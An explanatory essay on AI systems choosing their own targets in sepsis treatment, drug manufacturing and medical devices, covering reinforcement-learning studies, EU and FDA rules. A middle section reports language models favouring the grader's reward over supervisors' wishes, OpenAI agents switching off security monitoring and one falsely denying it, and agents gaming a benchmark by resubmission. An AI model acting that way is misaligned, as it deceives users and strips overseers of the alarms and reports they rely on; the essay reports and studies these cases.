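Researchers have tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to the highest total "reward". The reward is the target in numerical form. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

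The program learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital. The researchers cut each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions. The program learned a policy, a rule that recommends one of the 25 actions in each state.

They then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. These records didn't include survival at 90 days, so they used death in hospital instead. On a scale from −100 to +100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment. The policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the clinicians' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses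 close to the recommended ones.

No patient was treated by the system, so all of this depends on estimating from old records what would have happened. The standard method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) ÷ (probability that clinicians take it).

If the policy always recommends exactly one action, a single mismatch with the doctor's choice makes the patient's weight zero, which removes the patient from the estimate. If doctors agree with the policy 60% of the time at each step, the chance that they agree at all 13 steps is 0.6¹³, or about 1 in 770.

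### How the evaluation could mislead

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had described this problem a few months earlier in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Three of them also worked on the AI Clinician. The group trained a similar policy on sepsis records. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for about 15 hours on average, compared with about 52 hours for intensive care patients in general.

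One of their estimators even rated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the doctors' treatment. That estimate counted only patients who had received neither, and they were less ill to begin with.

Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that a policy must be good if patients whose doses matched it died least often. They plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses and got the expected U-shaped curve. But they got much the same curve for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will look good on such a plot. The AI Clinician study used a similar plot as supporting evidence.

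Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised these doubts about the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in a figure from the AI Clinician study, a "zero-drug" policy beat the clinicians in most of the 500 versions of the model. They also rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while the program recommended no treatment. They partly blamed the reward, arguing that because it ignored blood pressure, the program could not learn how the drugs and blood pressure were related.

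Komorowski and colleagues replied that the zero-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients and so can't be compared with the other estimates. They argued that if the AI policy had benefited from the same bias, it would mostly have recommended no drugs, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They dismissed the single patient as a cherry-picked example from a different model, since Jeter and colleagues had used hourly data and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They defended 90-day survival as the outcome that matters to patients, and stressed that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

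The reply is convincing on the rebuilt model, which differed too much from the original to be a good test of it. It is weaker on the evaluation. It says the zero-drug policy scored well because the method compares different groups of patients, but that could distort the AI policy's score in other ways. Both sides wanted patients to survive, and their dispute over the reward was mostly about whether blood pressure predicts survival well enough to include.

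A system that chose its own target from such records would run into the same problem. Patients who received few drugs tended to live, so the system might choose low drug use as its target. Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar when their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Hardly any such patients had gone untreated, so the records contained little evidence against minimal treatment.

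### Sepsis studies in 2025 and 2026

Later work has used more detailed rewards and more careful statistics. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Their reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply), an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. The researchers set the weight of each part in advance.

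The researchers trained the model on 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. When the doctors' decisions matched the model's, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). The researchers checked for hidden differences between patients in several ways. One check used an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect, which was whether death fell in an odd or even time block. These checks make the result more credible than the 2018 one, but the study still compares patients whose doctors made different choices. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah, quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these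 decisions better than clinicians do.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, came closer to letting a system choose the target. A language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a second model to give every four-hour step a reward, so that stays with better scores would have a higher total reward R. The method starts from a standard formula for the probability that stay i ranks above stay j:

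exp(Rᵢ) ÷ (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

If one stay's R is 2 points higher than another's, the odds that it ranks higher are about 7 to 1. Tan and colleagues found that the resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock. Estimated mortality was about the same as with rewards based on outcomes such as death. This suggests that software can extract a fuller measure of recovery from doctors' notes than survival alone provides.

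But the researchers wrote the scale. A 5 means survival with a good recovery, and a 3 means survival with severe unresolved complications. A 2 means death after a long or largely irreversible illness, and a 1 means death after a rapid decline that doctors might have been able to change. The scale therefore ranks a slow death above a fast one, which makes sense for judging the quality of care, but some patients would surely rank them the other way round. The training method gives more weight to pairs of patients whose scores are further apart, so, other things being equal, the step from death to survival with severe complications (2 to 3) counts as much as the step from a partial to a good recovery (4 to 5). The ranking and spacing of the scores are value judgements, like the choice of w, and the language model didn't make them.

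Researchers still work mainly from old records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a steroid-dosing model on one hospital database and tested it on another, without treating any patients.

### Who agrees to the target, and who answers for it?

A patient who agrees to a treatment normally agrees to its aim too. Someone who accepts a harsh drug for a chance of living longer hasn't agreed to take it for some other purpose. If a system changed its target during treatment, say from survival to fewer days on a ventilator, the patient's consent might not cover the new trade-off. Patients with septic shock often can't be asked. Relatives and doctors then have to go by what they know of the patient's wishes, and little of that appears in the measurements a controller receives.

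One way round this is to split the choice. The patient, or someone speaking for the patient, would supply the values, such as w, and the system would look for the measurements and doses that serve them best. It would have to ask again before changing the values. This would keep most of the benefit of the software, because the faults in the 65 mmHg target are factual. But the system would no longer be fully choosing its own target.

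Responsibility is also harder to assign when nobody chose the target. A doctor who decides to put comfort before survival can explain the decision to the family and, if necessary, to a court or licensing body. In aviation, the FAA's position is that the designer and developer are responsible for whatever an AI system computes. If medicine adopted this position, there would at least be someone to hold responsible, but that person might never have considered the trade-off for the patient concerned. Gottesman and colleagues recommend that clinicians help choose the reward from the start, which would put a medical judgement on record before any patient is affected.

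### Do AI systems keep to the targets they are given?

Even a well-chosen target is of little use if the system pursues something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether language models aim for what their developers want or for what is rewarded by the "grader", the automated process that scores their answers. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually coincide.

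The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite claims. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the second copy's documents these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model's behavior depends only on what it has been taught about its developers' wishes, the first copy should keep the promise more often.

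The opposite happened when the team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions, although the trend was less consistent on some other tasks.

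AI agents in real use have also misread the limits on their work. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story, describes two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026. One agent, told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair. Another, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* adds that the company didn't rate the incidents among its most severe.

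The two incidents show how an agent can stay on its task and still drop a constraint, which in a hospital might be an alarm. They are too few to show how often this happens.

### Improving a measure and judging a proposal

AI systems are now very good at improving a measure that someone else has chosen. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the score on three to five public tests. For all ten faults, the best methods also worked on a test that the agents never saw.

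On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

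In one of their side experiments, the agents worked on only one test, and the improvement didn't carry over to others. A medical system that optimises a single proxy may have the same weakness, which is a reason to judge it on several measures and keep at least one hidden from it.

Models do much worse when they have to judge which of two proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between proposals for AI safety research with those of experienced humans. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on a set of pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

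Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. An agent trying to raise a test score learns within about an hour whether an idea worked, but a judge of proposals gets no such signal. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that hard-to-supervise work can contain systematic errors that both humans and AI agents miss, leaving everyone wrongly confident. Choosing a medical target is closer to judging a proposal, since the benefit to patients may take months or years to appear.

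The disagreement among researchers in *TASTE* also matters for the idea of a clinicians' panel. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% for judgements they had discussed and felt strongly about, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with clearly different scores. If clinicians disagree as much about treatment goals, a system's pass rate will depend heavily on who sits on the panel and which cases they see.

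### What this means for a narrow medical controller

Many medical controllers are too simple to fail in the ways that Højmark and colleagues describe. The AI Clinician is essentially a table that matches 750 states to 25 actions. It has no beliefs about who is grading it, and it takes no instructions that it could misread. The same is true of an insulin pump that follows a formula.

Such controllers can fail without understanding their own training. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program whose only decision was whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it recommended the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers let it recommend fluids and vasopressors as well, the overuse disappeared.

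The results from general AI systems apply more directly if a language model picks the controller's targets, much as one scored the discharge summaries for Tan and colleagues. Such a model reads instructions and could learn what its evaluators like. The exact rates wouldn't apply, because the o3 versions had no safety training and the tasks were about coding. *TASTE* is also indirect evidence, since a model that is poor at judging research proposals might be better at weighing treatment goals, about which far more has been written.

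A company could test its own model in the same way. It could train one copy to believe that the clinicians' panel rewards longer survival while patients prefer comfort, train another to believe the reverse, and give both the same cases. If each copy chose the targets it believed the panel would reward over those it believed patients would prefer, the panel's approval would be poor evidence of what the model would choose when nobody was grading it.

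## What may a learning model do in the manufacture of medicines?

Drug factories already let software change process settings by itself, as long as the settings stay within limits a regulator has approved. Within those limits, a bioreactor controller could switch its target from yield to purity without new approval for the process. The rules for the software are much tighter, at least in Europe, where a draft annex would ban adaptive models from any use that directly affects patients or products. Several of the annex's other provisions would stop a model from choosing its own target even if regulators dropped that ban.

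### Room to move inside an approved process

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) brings regulators and drug companies together to write common technical guidelines. Its guideline Q8 describes the design space, the combinations of process settings and material properties that a company has shown to give acceptable quality. Once a regulator has approved the design space the company proposes, moving within it doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it normally starts a regulatory procedure.

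A design space can be more than a list of separate ranges, because settings interact. Suppose experiments on the bioreactor give this formula for the percentage of clumped antibody:

clumping = 1 + 0.75 × (T − 33) + 10 × |pH − 7.0|

If the specification allows up to 5% clumping, every temperature from 33 to 37 °C is acceptable at pH 7.0, where clumping rises from 1% at 33 °C to 4% at 37 °C. At pH 7.2 the last term adds 2 percentage points, so the highest acceptable temperature falls to about 35.7 °C.

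Real batches vary around what any formula predicts, so the company also needs a margin. With a margin of half a point, the limit at pH 7.2 drops to 35 °C. More experiments reduce the uncertainty about a model, but not the natural variation between batches. At a 2023 meeting of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the engineering firm Körber Pharma argued that companies had often allowed only for the uncertainty about the model, which made them far too optimistic about future batches (EMA, *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting*, 2024).

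A controller that maximises yield would run this bioreactor near 37 °C, and one that maximises purity would run it near 33 °C. Both temperatures are inside the design space at pH 7.0, so changing from one goal to the other needs no new approval for the process. But the evidence for the design space covers only the settings the company varied and the properties it measured. If the controller switched to maximising batches per year and cut the culture time from 14 days to 10, it would leave the design space unless the experiments had included shorter cultures. Experiments at steady temperatures are also weak evidence of what happens when a controller swings the temperature between 33 and 37 °C every hour.

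Guideline Q12 covers changes after approval. The company and the regulator agree which details of the process are "established conditions", meaning that the company must report any change to them. They also agree, according to risk, which changes need approval first and which need only a notification. For the bioreactor, the likely treatment would be:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Move from 37 to 33 °C at pH 7.0 | Free, with an entry in the batch record |
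| Fit an equivalent temperature probe | Free, or a notification if the probe is an established condition |
| Add a stricter limit on clumping during production | Notification |
| Raise the temperature limit to 38 °C | Approval first |
| Replace the laboratory test for clumping with a model's prediction | Approval first |
| Retrain the model that picks the temperature | Probably no filing if the design space stays the same, but change control inside the factory |

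A company can also ask a regulator to approve a plan for a future change, including the tests it will run. If the tests succeed, the company can make the change with less regulatory review. Q12 calls this plan a post-approval change management protocol, and it closely resembles the PCCP for medical devices. The EU's revised rules on changes give both the design space and the protocol a legal basis (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU's working group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell in an interview that these tools usually depend on a better understanding of the product and process. If a controller found good settings but nobody understood why they worked, it would therefore do little to help the company get a wider design space.

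### What already runs automatically

In advanced process control, a controller uses a model of the process to predict where it is heading and adjusts several settings together. At the EMA meeting, the Austrian research centre RCPE described its use on a production line that turns powder into tablets without stopping. A neural network predicted the size of the granules from the machine settings, and a controller used such predictions to hold the size at its target. Another model estimated how much moisture was left after drying. In test runs with deliberate disturbances, the line handled them better and wasted less material than under its standard controls. These were prototypes, and RCPE kept a central role for operators, who received suggestions when the software detected a fault.

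ICH's guideline Q13 covers continuous production of this kind. A company needs to know how a disturbance travels down the line to remove the affected material. Suppose a powder feeder fails for 2 minutes on a line that makes 25 kg an hour, and mixing spreads the fault over another 10 minutes of output. The company must then discard 12 minutes of production, or 5 kg. Software can do this without stopping the line or involving an operator.

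In real-time release testing, the company judges the finished product from data collected during production, instead of waiting for some or all of the laboratory tests. RCPE's machine-learning model for this purpose predicted how quickly a tablet would dissolve. If a company released tablets based on such a prediction, an error in the model could let bad tablets reach patients, whereas later tests would usually reveal an error in a model that only helps to plan experiments.

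Locked models are also common in visual inspection. The software vendor IntuitionLabs reports in *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) that the drug company Merck used an inspection platform called HawkAVI to halve the number of good products it rejected. In all these systems, people set the software's target, whether a granule size, a rate of dissolving or a definition of "defect".

### The European draft

The draft Annex 22 of July 2025 applies to "critical" uses of AI, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only locked models that always give the same output for the same input. Under the PIC/S text, models that keep learning, models with probabilistic output (which can give different results for identical inputs), and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

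The draft would rule out the bioreactor controller that retrains after every batch if its use is critical, but whether it is critical is open to dispute. The company could argue that the design space protects the product, so the controller has no direct impact on quality. An inspector could reply that the controller determines whether a batch has 1% or 4% clumping. The draft doesn't define "direct impact", so either reading is possible.

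For permitted models, the draft expands on the usual steps of describing the intended use, setting pass marks and testing. Where it makes sense, the company divides the inputs into subgroups. For a camera that inspects vials, these might be cracks, particles and wrong fill levels, each with its own pass mark. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company also has to know how well its human inspectors perform, which many companies may never have measured.

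The test data must be independent of development. If the company sets aside part of its existing data for testing, it should do so before training starts, and the developers should never have access to that part. The company logs who opens the test data, and when and how many times it uses them. This log matters because a test set becomes less reliable with reuse, though the draft sets no maximum number of uses. The draft also advises against artificial test data, such as data made with generative AI, unless the company can fully justify using them. The continual validation method of Sun, Zeng and Wang would need such a justification because it depends on simulated drug studies.

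During testing, the system should record which features led to each decision, and reviewers should check that these features make sense. A camera that rejects vials because of a reflection on the conveyor belt might score well in the test and fail when the lighting changes. The system should also log the model's confidence in each output, where this applies. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer.

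Before using the model, the company places it under change control and sets up a way to detect unauthorised changes. It then monitors the model's performance and checks whether the input data have drifted from the test data. The draft also allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process. Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, considers this monitoring the harder part, because most teams know more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently.

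### Would a self-chosen target pass without the ban?

Suppose the final annex allowed adaptive and probabilistic models, and the bioreactor controller switched from yield to purity overnight. The other provisions would apply as follows:

| Provision | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Breached, because nobody had described or approved the new task |
| Acceptance criteria | Breached, because nobody had set a pass mark for the new task before testing |
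| At least as good as the old process | Unclear, since purity rises and yield falls |
| Independent test data | Still met for the old task, but the company has not tested the new one |
| Confidence threshold | Met, but no help |
| Change control | Breached if the new target counts as a change to the model, system or process |
| Detection of unauthorised changes | Should raise an alarm if it covers the target as well as the software |
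| Monitoring | May show the fall in yield, but the input data look normal |

The owner of a planner with frozen parameters could argue that change control doesn't apply when the planner adopts a new aim, because the model hasn't changed and the aim is just another output. The rules on intended use would still prohibit the new aim.

The confidence threshold fails for a different reason. A confidence score measures the model's certainty in its answer to the question it is working on. If an inspection model changed its own goal to maximising speed and began to treat hairline cracks as harmless, it could pass cracked vials with high confidence, and the threshold would not catch them.

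### Objections and second thoughts

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. It drew about 1,300 comments according to EMA (2026), but Ib Alstrup of the Danish Medicines Agency, who leads the drafting, put the number at 5,600 in a talk summarised by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation*. Different ways of counting may explain the gap, since the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* encouraged trade bodies to combine their members' comments into joint responses.

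ISPE (2025) objected to the ban itself. It asked regulators to allow dynamic and probabilistic models, including large language models, in critical uses when a company can justify them on grounds of science and risk. It also argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical is too crude, because risk is a matter of degree. ICH already sorts process models into three levels by their impact on product quality, and ISPE wanted the annex to build on those levels.

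ISPE also suggested measures suited to probabilistic models, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a vial a 90% chance of being defective scores 0.01 if the vial is defective and 0.81 if it isn't. The score addresses part of the regulators' concern because a company can use it to test whether a model's stated uncertainty is accurate even when its outputs vary, though someone must still decide what counts as a defect.

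Before the draft appeared, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA, 2024) had similarly argued that companies should handle AI within the existing GMP rules. Their approach would depend on the AI's context of use, how much control it has, and how much people take part in decisions.

Regulators have taken these objections seriously. In December 2025, Alstrup described three options for language models in critical uses: keep the ban, require human oversight, or rely on technical guardrails, which block or flag bad outputs. Alstrup pointed to research suggesting that people become less vigilant when a system is usually right, which weakens the case for human oversight. The drafting group was also considering replacing "critical" with language about high-impact errors that are hard to detect. By May 2026, Cuddy described the group's main task as deciding whether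 to judge models by their impact instead of by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic.

The EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather evidence on this. The first day was open to the public online, and on the second day the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations for all six topics. Martin Heitmann, who helped lead ISPE's 2025 guide to AI, presented on validation. His experience was useful, but the agenda lists no academic speaker for any topic, even though the EMA had invited academics.

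In *Good manufacturing practice*, its web page about the workshop, the EMA asked how to validate an adaptive model and how guardrails could stay effective while the model changes. It also asked whether any critical decisions exist for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. None of the published questions concerns who sets a model's aim.

The EMA expected a report from the workshop, but it doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026. It also hadn't announced which option the drafting group had chosen. In February the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft when Bhandari wrote about it in November. For now, the ban is only a proposal, and European factories work under the general GMP rules and the older Annex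 11 on computerised systems.

### The American approach

The United States has no equivalent of the proposed ban. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) that the general GMP regulations apply to AI as they do to any other control, and that "regulatory silence is not a prohibition". An American manufacturer could therefore propose a bioreactor controller that retrains, if it could validate the controller and keep its changes under control. The difficulties with sample size and repeated testing would remain.

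The FDA has mostly issued broad principles. The industry federation IFPMA (2026) lists an FDA advanced manufacturing initiative that makes AI a priority, and a 2025 draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, including their manufacture. The draft guidance grades a model by how much it influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. ISPE recommended that the EMA consider a similar graduated approach.

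In January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach and management over the whole life cycle, according to EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. A model that sets its own goals fits poorly with a clear context of use, but the principles are not binding.

RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that the FDA's drug centre has added AI to its list of planned guidance. However, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, says that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace uncertain. The FDA's website now files its AI documents under "Super Intelligence" (FDA, 2026), the term that an executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence" at federal agencies.

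The clearest evidence of how the FDA treats AI in a factory is a warning letter from April 2026, described in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*. Purolea Cosmetics Lab had used AI to write its procedures, product specifications and master production records. Its quality unit, which checks that products meet the rules, had not properly reviewed these documents. The company had also never validated its process, and when inspectors asked why, staff said the AI agent had never told them it was necessary. The FDA rejected this excuse, and the company has since stopped making drugs.

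Lawyers quoted by BioSpace see the letter as ordinary enforcement, since the FDA has often criticised companies for weak quality units. But the case comes closer than most manufacturing examples to an AI system choosing its own targets, because a specification defines what counts as an acceptable product. The FDA insisted that qualified people review the AI-drafted specification, but it didn't object to the use of AI to draft it. That position would allow an AI system to propose a target but not to adopt one by itself.

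### Who answers for a batch?

In the United States, the manufacturer's quality unit must approve or reject each batch. The EU gives the decision to a named individual, the Qualified Person. EU law on human medicines requires this person to certify that the company made and checked each batch in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The new GMP regulation for veterinary medicines, which took effect in July 2026, also includes certification by a Qualified Person, as Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains.

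The Qualified Person doesn't have to watch every step and may rely on colleagues and on the company's quality system, but companies can't pass the responsibility to a supplier. Alstrup described an inspection of clinical trial work at a large drug company, which found that a critical electronic system had not been validated. The company had relied on its cloud vendor's assurances, and the vendor then refused to deal with the auditors. The dispute delayed a product's approval by four months. A company that bought a self-directed controller and couldn't examine how the controller chose its targets might end up in the same position.

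Suppose the bioreactor controller switches from optimizing yield to optimizing purity halfway through a batch, and the finished antibody passes every test. The Qualified Person can't certify the batch on the test results alone, because tests on samples miss many faults. If 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated, a sterility test on 20 vials has only an 18% chance of including a contaminated one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Certification also depends on evidence that the company followed a validated process, and the switch has put that evidence in doubt.

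Under Annex 16 of the European rules, which covers certification, a Qualified Person may still certify a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process if the product meets its registered specifications and an investigation shows that the effect on quality is negligible. A single unexpected change of target might qualify, but a controller designed to change its targets would be hard to fit under this provision because its owner could hardly call the next change unexpected.

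The company could instead hold the batch. The controller would record its new target, and the Qualified Person would wait while experts assessed the change and decided whether the batch was acceptable. The system would have acted without prior approval, but no patient would receive the medicine until people had agreed to it. If the new target was a poor choice, the company would lose only the batch. This would keep the Qualified Person's duty intact, but using an unapproved target in a commercial batch would still conflict with the draft's rules on intended use.

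Real-time release would make that arrangement riskier, especially if one model both steered the process and predicted product quality. Suppose the model underestimates clumping at 36.5 °C. A controller that searches for high yield with acceptable predicted clumping would tend to settle at that temperature, and the same wrong prediction would then support the batch's release. A separate laboratory test for clumping would give the Qualified Person evidence produced independently of the controller.

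## What may a medical device change about itself after approval?

In the United States, a medical device may change after approval without a new review if the FDA has agreed in advance to the kind of change and the test it must pass. The agency is willing to consider plans in which software makes the update with no person involved, so a device could in principle retrain itself and put the result into use. The device's intended use must stay the same. European law similarly distinguishes a change in how a device works from a change in what it is used for.

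Without such an agreement, the FDA generally requires a follow-on submission when a device needs changes after it reaches the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A model that improved every week could need 52 submissions a year. The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019 to avoid this, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. FDA staff said in a webinar that the law covers every type of device, not only software or AI.

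### The three parts of an American plan

The FDA's December 2024 guidance, reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device have three parts. The first, a description of modifications, lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include better accuracy after retraining on more data of the same kind, compatibility with another make of scanner, and use in a subgroup of the patients for whom the device was already authorised.

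The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

- how the company collects data and keeps the test data away from developers
- how it retrains the model, and what triggers retraining
- how it tests the new version, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand
- how it delivers the update, informs users and monitors the results

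If a version fails its test and the company can't resolve the failure, the company records the failure and doesn't release the version. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted file. Deciding whether this exception applies takes judgement, because a system that could dismiss its own failures could keep testing until it passed by luck.

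The third part is an impact assessment, in which the company compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes affect one another. Suppose one change lowers an alarm's blood oxygen threshold from 90% to 88%, and another adds a sensor that reads 2 points too high. Either change alone would delay the alarm until the true level fell to 88%. With both, the alarm would not sound until the true level fell to 86%.

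The FDA reviews the plan with the device. Once it has authorised both, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. Departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and selling it across state lines would then be illegal.

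### A patient monitor that retrains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity.

The FDA doesn't specify the numbers, so suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the allowed loss is 2 percentage points. The company must show that the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and has a sensitivity of at least 88%. If it passes, the company updates the labelling, informs users and releases the model. Because the company compares every new version with the original device, a series of small losses, known as bio-creep, can't take sensitivity below 88% unless a test gives a wrong result.

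In the second scenario, the retrained model can unexpectedly predict instability before it begins, while its false alarm rate and sensitivity are unchanged. The manufacturer wants to add this to the device's stated uses, but it needs a new submission because the existing plan didn't include this change or any method for testing predictions of a future state. The FDA might well authorise the new use through that submission.

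The other examples follow the same pattern:

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering a version directly to patients |
| Ventilator settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
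| Ultrasound assistant | Detecting abnormalities in the shoulder more accurately | Claiming better performance in a subgroup of children |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Finding more misplaced tubes and working with more X-ray machines | Detecting air trapped around the lung |
| Imaging system supplied with a drug | Finding possible cancers faster without losing accuracy | Using data from a new patient population, or a different dose of the drug |

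The new function of the feeding tube software was as accurate as the old one, but it needed a submission because the plan didn't cover that task.

### Automatic updates and local updates

The FDA guidance applies to updates made by people, by software or by both. It equates automatic updates with "continuous learning". The plan should identify which changes are automatic. Manufacturers must apply for permission to use automatic updates. The FDA "will consider" plans that include them, but it regards them as more complex and will weigh the device's benefits and risks, the particular changes and its own experience. It advises manufacturers to define boundaries or guardrails for the automatic updates and to discuss them with the agency before applying.

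Updates may also be global, with the same change on every device, or local, with changes that differ between hospitals or patients. For local updates, the plan should describe the conditions that justify a difference. The plan should also give the expected frequency of updates, which can range from once a year or less to continuous adaptation. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for patients with a particular medical condition and installs the result only at the sites where it applies. A healthcare provider still enters the recommended settings into the ventilator.

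Under such a plan, the intensive care monitor's software could retrain every month on new data and test the result on cases not used in training. If the new version had a sensitivity of at least 88% and significantly fewer false alarms, the software would install it overnight. Otherwise it would keep the old one. No one would approve each update, but people would have chosen the purpose, the measures, the pass marks and the source of the test cases.

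The FDA guidance notes that American quality rules require manufacturers to review and approve changes to a device's design, but it doesn't explain how they would do so for a change that software makes alone. A manufacturer could perhaps argue that it approved the procedure in advance, but a cautious one would want the FDA to accept that argument before relying on it.

Testing local updates also takes a lot of data. Suppose the retrained monitor is as good as the original, with a sensitivity of 90%. To have an 80% chance of showing that its sensitivity is above 88%, the company would need roughly 1,500 to 2,000 episodes of instability, depending on how strict the test is. If it retrained the monitor separately for 20 hospitals and tested each version to the same standard, it would need at least 30,000 episodes.

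### Where a self-chosen target would fall

An American plan can leave a system some freedom over its training target. The FDA lists loss functions among the parts of a device that a plan might change. A loss function is the formula for the error that training is meant to minimise, so changing it changes the target. The monitor's software might try five loss functions that penalise missed episodes to different degrees, and keep the one that produced the fewest false alarms. This search could be acceptable if the plan described it, because every candidate would be given the same test.

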